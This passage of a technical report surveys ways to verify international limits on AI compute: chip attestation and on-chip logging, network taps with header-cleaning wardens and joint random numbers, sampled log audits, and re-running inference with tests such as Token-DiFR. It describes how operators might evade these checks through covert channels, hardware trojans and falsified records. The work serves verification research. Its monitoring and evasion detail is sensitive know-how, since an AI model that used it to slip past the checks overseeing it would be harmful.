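The firmware could test the label against the chip's behavior. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the operator declare each job as training or inference and say where in memory the model's weights and data will be. System software would then examine the code and the movement of data for signs of training, such as chips regularly combining their results to update the weights. A determined operator could disguise training by hiding the trained weights in output that looks harmless. The report lists finding reliable checks against this as an open research problem.

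### What present hardware attests

AI chips already have some of these features, because companies that rent computing power want to keep their data secret from the machines' owner. *Confidential computing* encrypts a customer's data and isolates it while a program runs, so that the owner should not be able to read or alter it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer it. Huawei, Google and Graphcore have also built or announced versions. In one pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used confidential computing to run safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

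Before sending any data, a customer can ask the GPU for an attestation, which identifies the chip and its firmware and shows whether its protections are on. Root-of-trust chips in servers do similar work for the servers' own firmware. Google designed one called Titan, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source design that chipmakers can build into their processors.

None of these attestations contains a history of workloads. If a GPU attests at 09:00 on day 31, the inspector learns which firmware it was running at that moment, but not what it computed on day 30 or for how long. Confidential computing also makes inspection harder in one respect, because it is designed to stop outsiders from seeing what a chip is doing.

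An operator could lodge an attestation every hour along with its roots. This would show that the approved firmware was present at 720 moments in a month, but the operator might run other firmware in between. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests requesting attestations at random times and requiring a fast reply, although a data center with no outside connection might be unable to answer.

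Certificates for individual workloads would be closer to a compute log. The chip would sign a statement that certain code and data produced a certain model, or that a certain model produced a certain reply. A limited version already exists as open-source software.

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated several commercial attestation systems. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. This is reasonable for cloud computing, where the customer mainly fears hackers and dishonest administrators. In an arms-control agreement, however, the suspected cheat owns the building and can study a chip in a laboratory for months. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers current products adequate for limited use with less sensitive data, but would not expect industry to reach the security that states demand in arms control.

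### The case for logging on the chip

A chip can record its own work directly. Devices outside it have to infer what it is doing from its traffic or power use, which leaves room for error and deception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that on-chip logging could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error.

Shavit proposes two ways for an accelerator to protect the hashes of its weight snapshots. The firmware can store them in permanent on-chip memory that no other software can write to. This option suits a data center with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign each hash, send it to a server that the inspector trusts, and stop working until the server acknowledges it.

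The second method prevents the operator from quietly dropping a hash, but it makes the data center dependent on the server. In the running example, with one snapshot per chip every ten days, about 417 chips would stop during a one-hour outage. Many more might have to wait, because the chips in a large training run have to stay synchronized.

Firmware can log only if the operator installs it. Shavit would have chips accept only signed firmware and have manufacturers sign only versions that keep the log. The chip must also refuse to go back to older signed versions that lack logging. Otherwise, an operator could run an old version between visits and install the new one just before the inspectors arrive. An early attestation of the update would also expose this, especially if the operator had to lodge it.

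Nvidia has already used firmware to restrict what its customers could compute. In 2021 it limited how fast some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model. The episode shows that such controls can work on a large scale but depend on the manufacturer avoiding mistakes.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, that would put the monitoring in a separate *guarantee processor* next to the AI chip. A sealed enclosure contains the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, which all data and instructions pass through when entering or leaving. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. This mechanism has no connection to the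 guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger it remotely.

Guarantee processors in different enclosures could exchange signed messages and combine their records. A data center could then prove that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. In the running example, the inspector could check a total for thousands of chips without opening their individual records.

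The processors could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might stop working unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months. This would keep security fixes current, but whoever controlled the updates could switch off another country's data centers, so they suggest that a group of states could control the rules jointly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an alternative in which the operator's own chips issue the permits and the inspector only monitors the requests. The inspector would then know which chips were active but could not stop them.

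Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the idea is feasible, though they expect early versions may have weaker security and support simpler rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses both retrofits and changes to new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

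### The case against relying on it between rivals

The security record of commercial hardware is mixed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out the case for on-chip logging but also collects much of the evidence against it. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's TPM, which had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust products. Most of the experts interviewed on the subject would have preferred a processor dedicated only to security, which Nvidia's GPUs lacked.

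Hackers regularly broke the secure boot on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. AI chips may also become more secure, but software can't fix a flaw in a chip's permanent circuits or memory. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to the report.

Shavit accepts that an operator with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation. He argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways nearly impossible to hide, so inspectors should examine a random sample. They would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering, either on site or at a neutral facility. If the operator had tampered with 1,000 of the running example's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 178 would have an 83% chance of including at least one of them. But inspection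 helps only if tampering leaves a visible trace, and an operator could buy identical chips and practice in secret until it found a method that left none.

Either side may also distrust the manufacturer. If the accelerators come from a company in the operator's own country, a government that controls the company could demand copies of the device keys it installs. The government could then sign false records for all 100,000 chips with valid signatures. If the chips come from the inspector's country, the operator worries instead that they might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

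Shavit acknowledges that a chipmaker and an operator could collude to make chips with a built-in way to disable the log, but leaves the problem open. A foreign factory adds another party that both sides must trust. Most chip companies rely on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), by the US standards agency NIST.

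Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" efforts to build general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rival states can both trust. In his design, a state never trusts a digital chip made outside its own country, even after inspecting it. He also expects new AI hardware to take years to reach data centers, but he wants a system that states could install within weeks or months.

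He points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides of a treaty could trust. By his account, they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. An AI accelerator is far more complicated than a device that checks a warhead.

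### Whether rivals could check each other's chips

The disagreement depends largely on what inspectors could learn by taking chips apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that manufacturers disclose the relevant parts of their designs and that inspectors compare these with a random sample of finished chips. A laboratory would strip each chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope.

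A modern chip can have about 100 layers, so this would be slow. To speed it up, the laboratory could strip 100 copies of the chip to different depths and scan them in parallel. At $30,000 each, that would destroy $3 million worth of chips, or 0.1% of the running example's accelerators. The laboratory could also scan only the part that handles the keys and the log. Inspectors would still have to establish that the disclosed design had no back door, since a chip can match a malicious design.

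Cankaya cites an attack that might survive such an examination. Researchers altered the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, without adding components or changing the layout. He describes the change as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites research suggesting that inspectors could find some other Trojans, including analog ones, by removing layers of the chip. This does not fully address the dopant attack, because comparing layouts will not reveal a change that leaves the layout intact.

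In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to protect chips from design through manufacture and found that no single technique is enough. They recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most harm if compromised. Neutral organizations could carry out the checks, and manufacturers could share data without exposing all their secrets. They hope to make trust in hardware measurable, even between geopolitical competitors. A logging device would be a good candidate for the strictest checks, because one hidden flaw could discredit the records of an entire data center.

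A logging device simpler than an AI chip would be easier to check. An AI chip has to run fast and sell well, and its designers often give up some security for speed. The designers of a separate logging device can put security first, choose their own suppliers and publish the whole design. For this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds the hardware problems less severe when the monitoring equipment is outside the chip. Harack and colleagues also describe a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data center that both sides have verified. They think states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years with a serious effort.

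Cankaya also wants simple devices, but in his design each side uses its own processors to check the other's results, so the two sides don't have to trust the same device. Each state must still be able to trust the chips it makes itself, and he acknowledges that securing a supply chain even to this standard takes years and expensive facilities. He also assumes physical security, with cameras, sensors or guards watching the equipment the whole time.

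States could therefore use the two approaches together or one after the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states might begin with methods that are closer to ready and add on-chip logging once they have more secure chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. The four that include on-chip verification all include monitoring from outside the chip as well.

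## Recording traffic at the boundary when no chip is trusted by both sides

An AI cluster is useful to its operator only if data can get in and results can get out. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the traffic that enters and leaves the cluster instead of relying on the chips' own reports. The network taps introduced earlier would sit on every cable between the cluster and the outside world and send the inspector hashes of everything that passes, while the operator keeps the plaintext. The operator would still write the manifest that explains the traffic, but the evidence would come from the taps.

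Taps make it hard for an operator to use the results of a forbidden job without leaving a record, though they do not stop the operator from running the job. If the operator trains a secret model and sends the weights out of the building on day 40, the weights pass through a tap. The inspector then holds hashes of that traffic, which the operator may later have to explain.

The tap has to read customers' data to hash it, so neither side would accept a tap that only the other could check. Each side therefore uses its own chips to check the other's. Cankaya calls this "watching the watchers" in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, and says his team developed it during a research challenge run by Apart Research, an AI safety organization.

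### One request through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues call their equipment the *Secure Gateway Device*. A large data center would probably need many of them working in parallel, perhaps one for each group of a few thousand accelerators.

A customer's chatbot prompt reaches the data center as encrypted packets. A front-end server decrypts them and passes them to the gateway, the only way into the cluster. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the operator has to supply the keys later. The operator might be unable to do so for customers who use confidential computing, which can keep the keys even from the data center's owner.

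Each packet has a payload, here part of the prompt, and headers, which specify the payload's destination and its place in the sequence. Senders can choose some header values freely and could hide messages in them. For example, the customer's computer picks a port number for each connection, and could convey one bit by choosing port 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 requests per second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. When a machine in the data center opens a connection, it typically has 28,232 ports to choose from, enough to convey almost 15 bits per connection.

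The gateway overwrites these values, which makes it what engineers call an *active warden*. It replaces the port number with a random one and records the original in a table so it can direct replies correctly. Under TCP, a common internet protocol, the sender also picks a starting number for counting the data it sends. The warden replaces this with a random number and shifts the numbering of every later packet in the connection by the difference. It cannot use zero or a fixed formula here, because an attacker who can predict the starting number may be able to hijack the connection. It does set padding bits, which only fill out short packets, to zero.

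The timing of packets could also carry a message, so the gateway stores them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The gateway can also fix how many packets each connection sends in an interval and the order in which connections take turns. Customers would hardly notice a delay of 10 milliseconds, the length Cankaya and colleagues use in one calculation. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* gives a model's usual response time as 10 to 100 milliseconds per token.

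The payloads go to a hash processor, which hashes them in groups, such as the 150-packet groups in the earlier example. It leaves out the headers, because networks seldom keep them for long and the operator could not reproduce a hash that covered a lost header. The accelerators then process the prompt. The reply leaves by the same route in reverse, and the gateway cleans and hashes it the same way.

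### Checking the hashes as they leave

The hash processor belongs to the inspector, but it sits in the operator's building and handles customers' data. If it were rigged to leak that data, it could send out 32 encrypted bytes of a conversation in place of a hash, and both would look random. The operator has the same packets, so it can detect the substitution by calculating the correct hash and comparing it with what the processor sent.

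An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The simplest kind is two glass fibers with their cores fused together, so part of the light crosses from one to the other. The inspector and the operator receive the same signal, and no chip controls what the operator sees. An even split leaves each side with half the light, a loss of 3 decibels, according to the Fiber Optic Association's guide *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices*. Splitters generally work in both directions, so the design adds optical isolators, which let light through only one way. These prevent the operator from interfering with the inspector's line through the splitter.

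Comparing hashes would not reveal a message hidden in the light, for instance in small changes of wavelength. The operator's device that re-times the hashes also removes such messages, because it converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits out again with its own laser. The operator could also use this device to hold each batch until it had checked every hash, so that no false hash would leave the building.

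The operator could alter the hashes as it sends them on, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the inspector's hash processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

The operator and the inspector timestamp the hashes on arrival, whereas in Cankaya's feasibility study the taps supply the timestamps. Timestamps added on arrival are less exact because the operator's device delays the hashes slightly, but this hardly matters for rules about hours or days of computing.

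### The joint coin flip

The warden needs a constant supply of random numbers. If either the operator or the inspector chose them, that party could hide messages in the fields the warden is supposed to clean.

The two sides therefore generate each number together, using commitments. Suppose they need four random bits:

1. The operator's device draws 1011, and the inspector's device draws 0110. Each sends the other a salted hash of its number.
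2. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and salts, and each checks the other's against the hash.
3. Both combine the two numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1101.

To make the result 0000, the operator would have had to draw 0110, the same number as the inspector. It could not know that number when it committed to its own. The result is random as long as at least one side draws at random. Without the salts, a device could find the other's number by hashing all 16 possibilities.

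The devices prepare these numbers in bulk and use them strictly in order, so packets do not have to wait. Both sides also watch the cleaned packets through splitters and check that the warden put the right number in each field.

A dishonest device could still wait for the other side to reveal its number, work out the result and refuse to continue if the result was unfavorable. It could reject some batches of numbers this way, but the other side would notice each refusal. An agreement could count refusals toward the limit on faults that Cankaya wants both sides to set in advance.

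### Where trust now rests

No chip in this design needs the trust of both sides. The table shows how each side checks the parts it does not control.

| Part | Who controls it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Inspector | The operator recalculates the hashes |
| Device that sends the hashes on | Operator | The inspector's processor compares the hashes before and after |
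| Random-number devices | One for each side | Each side commits before it sees the other's number |
| Active warden | Either side | Both compare the cleaned packets with the agreed random numbers |
| Splitters and isolators | Either side | Both inspect the parts |

The optical parts are the only ones that both sides have to trust directly. They contain no logic or software, and Cankaya notes that an inspector can examine a fused splitter under a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy the part, he suggests making it easy to replace, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice. The equipment that turns light into bits contains a complicated signal-processing chip, which makes it much harder to inspect, so each side would need its own.

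Each side also has to trust its own processors. Cankaya and colleagues favor field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory cannot know what circuit the buyer will load, which makes it harder to plant a useful back door. Infodas, a German company, sells an FPGA-based network card approved for information classified as NATO SECRET. Cankaya would ideally have several simple devices from different supply chains calculate the same hashes, so that a flaw in one would produce mismatched hashes.

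All of this assumes the gateway is the only way out of the cluster. A hidden cable or a disk in a technician's pocket would bypass it. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their design, but Cankaya's system overview describes what monitoring for it would involve. Guards and sensors would continuously track who enters and what equipment they touch, and watch the cables to the taps and the area around the building. Other sensors would detect unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers. The inspector would supply those sensors, but they could send the inspector only an alarm.

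Cankaya thinks keeping hidden communication below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating it. At one kilobit per second, sending out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years, but sending a short written answer would take only a few seconds. Such a limit therefore protects much better against the theft of a model than against its secret use.

### Whether the equipment can keep up

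The traffic across the boundary is small by data-center standards. The 100,000-GPU data center that Cankaya and colleagues used for their storage estimates would send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, less than the capacity of a single 400-gigabit link.

One published FPGA circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, processes about 34 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues calculated from this rate that twelve copies would handle about 410 gigabits per second and take up roughly 13% of a chip that costs about $4,000. They did not build the twelve-copy design.

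Cankaya's feasibility study gives a similar traffic estimate of 0.77 gigabits per second for 256 GPUs, or about 300 gigabits per second for 100,000 GPUs. The agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because both rely on speeds reported by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and on the format in which OpenAI sends its replies. Both also leave out other traffic, such as file transfers and administrators' sessions, and Cankaya lists the real mix of traffic as an open question.

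To allow for this, the study prices a system for a hundred times the estimated traffic. For 200,000 GPUs, it would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers. These materials would cost $885,000, or about 0.01% of the roughly $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data center. Failures could cost more. In one of Cankaya's examples, a group of accelerators earns $100,000 a day and would lose all of that income while its tap was broken. The taps would need to be at least as reliable as the network around them.

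The warden may be harder to scale than the hashing, because it has to keep track of every open connection. NetWarden, a warden that researchers at Rice University built from a programmable switch, could track 200,000 connections. Cankaya and colleagues expect a data center to have far fewer, but their example implies about six million replies in progress at once. It produces 200 million tokens per second, and they put the time between a reply's tokens at about 30 milliseconds. These replies would fit into 200,000 connections only if each connection carried about 30 of them. Dividing the connections among many gateways, as they suggest for large data centers, would also help.

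### Taps at the stock exchange

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to monitor traders, who may have reason to cheat and sometimes try to disguise what they are doing. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, installed 60 FPGA-based devices from Arista to copy, timestamp and store its network traffic. European financial rules require timestamped records. Commercial devices of this type run at 10 to 400 gigabits per second.

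The example shows that taps can record fast traffic reliably enough for regulators, but it is weaker evidence of how they would work between rival states. An exchange chooses its own supplier and can read what it records, and the traders under suspicion do not control the building where the taps are. In a data center, the operator being inspected controls the building, and the inspector would see only hashes.

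### What engineers have tested

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering company Amodo Design describes its bench test of the hashing step. One machine generated artificial traffic at up to 400 gigabits per second, and a server with 32 processor cores tried to hash every packet. The test did not include an optical tap.

The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more when it used either of two fast algorithms, AES-GMAC and SipHash. It fell behind with packets of 512 bytes or less. The chatbot traffic that Cankaya and colleagues describe has about 200 bytes in each packet, which is in the range where the server fell behind. An operator would have to put more text in each packet, or the gateway would have to spread the work over several servers or use FPGAs.

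The two fast algorithms also conflict with the gateway's cross-checks, because both use a secret key and the operator cannot check the outgoing hashes without it. If the operator had the key, the hashes would no longer be binding, because neither algorithm is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding two inputs with the same hash. The operator could then present false data that matches an old hash. Amodo sees a possible advantage in keeping the key from the operator, since only the inspector's equipment could then produce a valid hash.

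The gateway therefore needs a hash function without a secret key. Amodo tested BLAKE3, which kept up only with 9,000-byte packets. BLAKE3 is much faster on long inputs, and in a separate test without network traffic it reached 400 gigabits per second once inputs were longer than about 4,000 bytes. Hashing packets in groups might therefore make it fast enough, since 150 short packets contain about 30,000 bytes, but Amodo only tested hashing each packet separately.

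The hashes also have to be long enough. A 400-gigabit link can carry up to 595 million packets per second. At that rate, 64-bit hashes would produce an accidental match after about nine seconds on average. With 128 bits it would take about 1,200 years, but an operator searching for a match would need only about 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. A chip as fast as the Bitcoin miner described earlier could make that many in about a day, so 256 bits is a safer choice.

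Amodo also tried Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor built for network equipment. Its encryption hardware reached only about 162 gigabits per second because the data had to pass through memory twice. Amodo left FPGAs, the chips that Cankaya and colleagues prefer, for future work.

| Part | What engineers have built | What exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic capture | Exchange taps, at up to 400 gigabits per second | A tap that rival states can both rely on |
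| Header cleaning | NetWarden, at 100 gigabits per second | A warden built into an FPGA's circuits |
| Hashing | Amodo's server, at 400 gigabits per second with large packets | Twelve hashing circuits on one FPGA |
| Complete gateway | A software simulation, at 39 megabits per second | The hardware, with its splitters and cross-checks |

Cankaya and colleagues think a first demonstration could consist of a gateway, a server running a model and another server that checks the results. Specialists would then have to try to defeat it. Cankaya also lists open practical questions, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

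### What boundary taps miss

Some information could still leave inside legitimate outputs. Cankaya and colleagues consider this by far the largest remaining leak and the main target for further work.

Boundary taps also reveal little about training. During a training run, accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, but little has to cross the boundary except the training data entering and the finished weights leaving. The internal traffic is also far heavier. A single 400-gigabit link between racks can carry 50 gigabytes per second, more than the estimated outside traffic of the whole 100,000-GPU data center. If every accelerator had one such link, the internal network could carry 125,000 times as much as crosses the boundary.

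For inference, the area behind the taps can be as small as a few hundred accelerators, because the taps record the prompts and replies that pass in and out. For training, the boundary may have to enclose the whole run, or the inspector needs more taps inside it.

Cankaya considers the storage network the best place for additional taps. He estimates that hashing all its traffic would cost about 0.3% to 0.5% of the data center's cost. The hashes would help inspectors establish which datasets and models the accelerators loaded and when they saved checkpoints. Taps on the optical links between accelerators could only sample the traffic, at about 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's cost. Nobody could store all of that traffic, so either the taps would have to keep the samples or the operator would have to reproduce them exactly.

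A splitter also takes light from the link it copies, and engineers don't yet know whether the fastest links have enough to spare. Amodo is studying this. Many connections within racks use copper wire, which a passive splitter cannot copy. Cankaya expects tapping copper to require at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin, along with help from the companies that make the networking chips.

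Taps placed too far apart could miss an entire training run. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips into a single group, and taps only on the links between groups would not record traffic inside a group. In the running example, 9,000 accelerators working at a third of full speed for 90 days could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twice the training limit in the earlier calculation for weight snapshots.

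An agreement could restrict internal traffic instead of recording it. In experiments with AI accelerators, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* found that bandwidth limits affect training and inference differently, which supports using such limits to block training while allowing inference. Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of individual server trays. Such limits would suit data centers that have agreed to run existing models without training new ones. The boundary taps could record those models' prompts and replies.

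## Opening records at an inspection and testing whether they are true

On day 90 the inspector holds 2,160 roots, and the operator holds the 12.96 billion records used to compute them. Nobody has time to examine every record, so the inspector opens a random sample. The inspector checks that each sampled record matches the root the operator lodged, then tests whether its content is true.

### The visit, step by step

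1. **Close the log.** The operator lodges a last root, and both sides confirm that they hold the same 2,160 roots.
2. **Draw.** The two sides generate random numbers between 0 and 12,959,999,999, one for each record they will open.
3. **Produce.** The operator has a fixed time, say an hour, to supply each record with its salt and its inclusion proof.
4. **Recompute.** The inspector hashes the record with the salt, follows the proof upward and compares the result with the lodged root.
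5. **Test the content.** The inspector checks the record against other evidence, chiefly by running the recorded computation again.

Suppose the draw gives 4,407,104,711. The log holds 100,000 records for each minute, so this number identifies the record for accelerator 4,711 at 14:31 on day 31. The operator produces that record, which lists a training job. Step 4 only confirms what the operator recorded at the time, and a computer can do it in a fraction of a second, while step 5 takes up most of the visit.

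### Why nobody should be able to predict the draw

An operator that knew in advance which records the inspector would open could keep those accurate and falsify the rest. The draw therefore has to happen after the operator has lodged the last root. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang use the same order in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, where the auditor signs the end of the trainer's hash chain before anyone opens the random seed that selects what to check.

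The operator also has reason to want a fair draw, because an inspector who could choose freely might open the records of the most secret project in the building and claim that chance had picked them. The joint coin flip described earlier for the gateway prevents this, and the two sides need to do it only once. They use the result as a seed *s* and calculate draw number *i* from H(*s* ‖ *i*), so either side can recalculate the whole list. The agreement should treat a refusal to continue after the draw as a failed inspection.

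As with the manifest, the operator must have committed to the supporting data beforehand. Otherwise it could use the hour in step 3 to invent a training run for the minute in question.

### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false. A single random draw finds a true record with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* draws find nothing but true records with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

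*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

To reach a chosen probability *P*, the inspector needs

*k* ≥ log(1 − *P*) / log(1 − *p*)

Suppose the operator misreports 5,000 of its 100,000 accelerators for 10 of the 90 days. This produces 72 million false records, and *p*, the share of records that are false, is 5% × 10/90, or about 0.56%. The inspector needs 538 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The formula does not include the size of the log, so 538 draws would also be enough for a log ten times as large with the same *p*.

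The tests in step 5 may miss some false records. If each test catches a false record with probability *q*, *pq* replaces *p* in the formula. A test that catches half of the false records raises the number of draws from 538 to 1,077.

| What the operator misreports | Share of false records | Draws for 95% detection | Draws if tests catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 accelerators for 90 days | 5% | 59 | 119 |
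| 5,000 accelerators for 10 days | 0.56% | 538 | 1,077 |
| 500 accelerators for 10 days | 0.056% | 5,391 | 10,784 |
| 500 accelerators for 1 day | 0.0056% | 53,922 | 107,845 |

An inspector needs roughly 3/*p* random draws for a 95% chance of detecting a violation that affects a fraction *p* of the records. Random sampling therefore works well only for large violations.

The right-hand column assumes that the tests miss false records by chance. An operator that knew how the tests worked would write only false records that the tests always miss. *q* would then be zero, and the tests would not detect any false records, however many draws inspectors made.

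The formula also assumes independent draws. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) has the inspector re-run 50 batches of 64 requests each and counts these as 3,200 draws, which gives the 96% chance mentioned earlier when 0.1% of the records are false. That count is right if the false records are scattered. If the operator falsified whole batches, the inspector would have made only 50 independent draws, and the chance would fall to about 5%. Drawing 3,200 single requests from different batches would avoid the problem.

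The required probability of detection depends on what the operator stands to lose. Cankaya borrows the term *covert adversary* from cryptography for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Such a party won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. The loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain if the chance of detection is 95%, but more than ten times as large if it is 10%.

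### When to choose records deliberately

An inspector can check far fewer records by using information from outside the log to target the draws. Suppose an employee reveals that something happened between day 31 and day 40, and 5% of the records from those ten days are false. Then 59 draws from that period are enough, instead of 538. Labels can help in the same way. If only a tenth of all records say "idle", and the operator has hidden all its false records among them, 53 draws from the idle records are enough.

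Targeted draws can be worthless if the tip behind them is wrong, and an operator that can guess the inspector's targets will put its false records elsewhere. Targeted draws also show the operator what the inspector suspects and give a dishonest inspector a way to look for secrets. An agreement could allow a limited number of targeted draws in addition to the random ones. In the example, 59 targeted draws would add only 11% to the 538 random ones.

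### What the tests compare

The inspector can most easily test the records by looking for contradictions among them. Besides checking the counters and job totals described earlier, the inspector can check that a chip recorded as idle did not draw 640 watts.

The inspector can also re-execute part of the recorded work to test whether the recorded inputs lead to the recorded outputs. For a minute spent serving customers, the operator supplies the prompts, the replies and the model. For a minute of training, it supplies the training data and the weights from the start and end of that minute. The inspector can also use the re-run to estimate how long the computation should have taken. If an operator claims that 5,000 accelerators worked for ten days on a job that 500 could have done in the same time, the re-run will expose the difference.

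A record marked "idle" gives the inspector no computation to repeat. The inspector can test it only against power readings, network traffic or other outside evidence, so a false "idle" may be the hardest label to disprove.

### Re-running records in a sealed facility

The operator will not hand an inspector its model weights or customers' conversations, so Cankaya's system overview puts the re-execution in a sealed room inside the data center, where each side has its own computer. The room's only connections to the outside are two controlled links.

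1. The inspector sends in the hashes to be opened over a one-way optical link. The sending end has only a laser and the receiving end has no light source. The operator watches the link through splitters to confirm that no signal travels back.
2. The operator supplies the matching plaintext, the relevant parts of the manifest and the details needed for the re-run.
3. Each computer reassembles the prompts, replies or files from the raw traffic and checks them against the hashes and the manifest.
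4. Each computer re-runs the computation.
5. Each computer then checks compliance, for instance whether the model was on the approved list. AI agents could read the conversations and look for forbidden uses.
6. The computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

If nothing is wrong, the result can contain only the hashes the inspector asked about. Otherwise, it can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data. The operator's equipment re-times the outgoing message, as it does the hashes from the taps.

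Fast AI chips are too complicated for either side to secure fully, even chips it made itself. Cankaya therefore proposes that each side use a very simple device to supervise its fast chips. The device might manage memory, compare results and confirm that both sides have signed a program before it runs. The inspector's computer will have held the operator's secrets, so the operator can't let it leave the building unless both sides are sure that its memory is empty.

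The room for re-running requests could be small, since one H100 at full speed could re-run a sample of 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each in about an hour. Cankaya estimates that this takes about 3.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token.

### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps only three digits can get two totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

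An AI accelerator splits each large sum into pieces, adds them in parallel and combines the results. The order of addition slightly affects the total, and it depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A model picks its next word by comparing scores, so a tiny difference can reverse a close comparison, and every later word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different replies, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

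Rounding differences between the original computation and an inspector's rerun give a dishonest operator an excuse for any mismatch. The operator could also hide messages in choices that look like rounding noise, or run unreported requests alongside the recorded ones. Researchers have tried tolerating the differences, preventing them and reproducing them exactly.

### Tolerating the differences

Karvonen and colleagues test whether a reply is close enough to what the declared model would have produced. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator records the *seed*, the starting value used to generate those random numbers, the inspector can reproduce them.

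Suppose the model scores "cat" at 5.1 and "dog" at 4.9, and the software adds random numbers of 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 5.3 and 5.8, so the software should pick "dog". In the inspector's re-run the totals might be 5.32 and 5.78, and "dog" still has the higher total. If the log records "cat", the token's penalty is the gap between the re-run totals, 0.46. Rounding differences can change the choice even when the operator is honest, but only when two totals are almost equal, so the resulting penalties are small. The inspector averages the penalties over many tokens.

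The only extra work this method, Token-DiFR, requires of the operator is recording the seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each setup. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, they could reliably tell when a provider had secretly compressed a model's weights to 4 bits per number. A milder form of compression took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

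The method works best when the inspector uses the same type of chip and software as the operator. When the researchers pooled results from different chips for the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic test no longer reliably detected their two smallest changes, one of which was a slight increase in the randomness of the replies. Combining the penalties differently restored good performance.

A faster test, Activation-DiFR, has the operator store a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. It detected 4-bit compression of the model from just two tokens. However, the fingerprint only shows that the declared model processed the text. An operator could write any text, run it through the model and store a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR is therefore more useful to an inspector worried about invented conversations.

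Both tests are statistical. Karvonen and colleagues judged performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An inspector who applied that rate to each of 538 checks would get about five false alarms per visit from an honest operator. The inspector could reduce that number by testing more tokens per record.

### Preventing the differences

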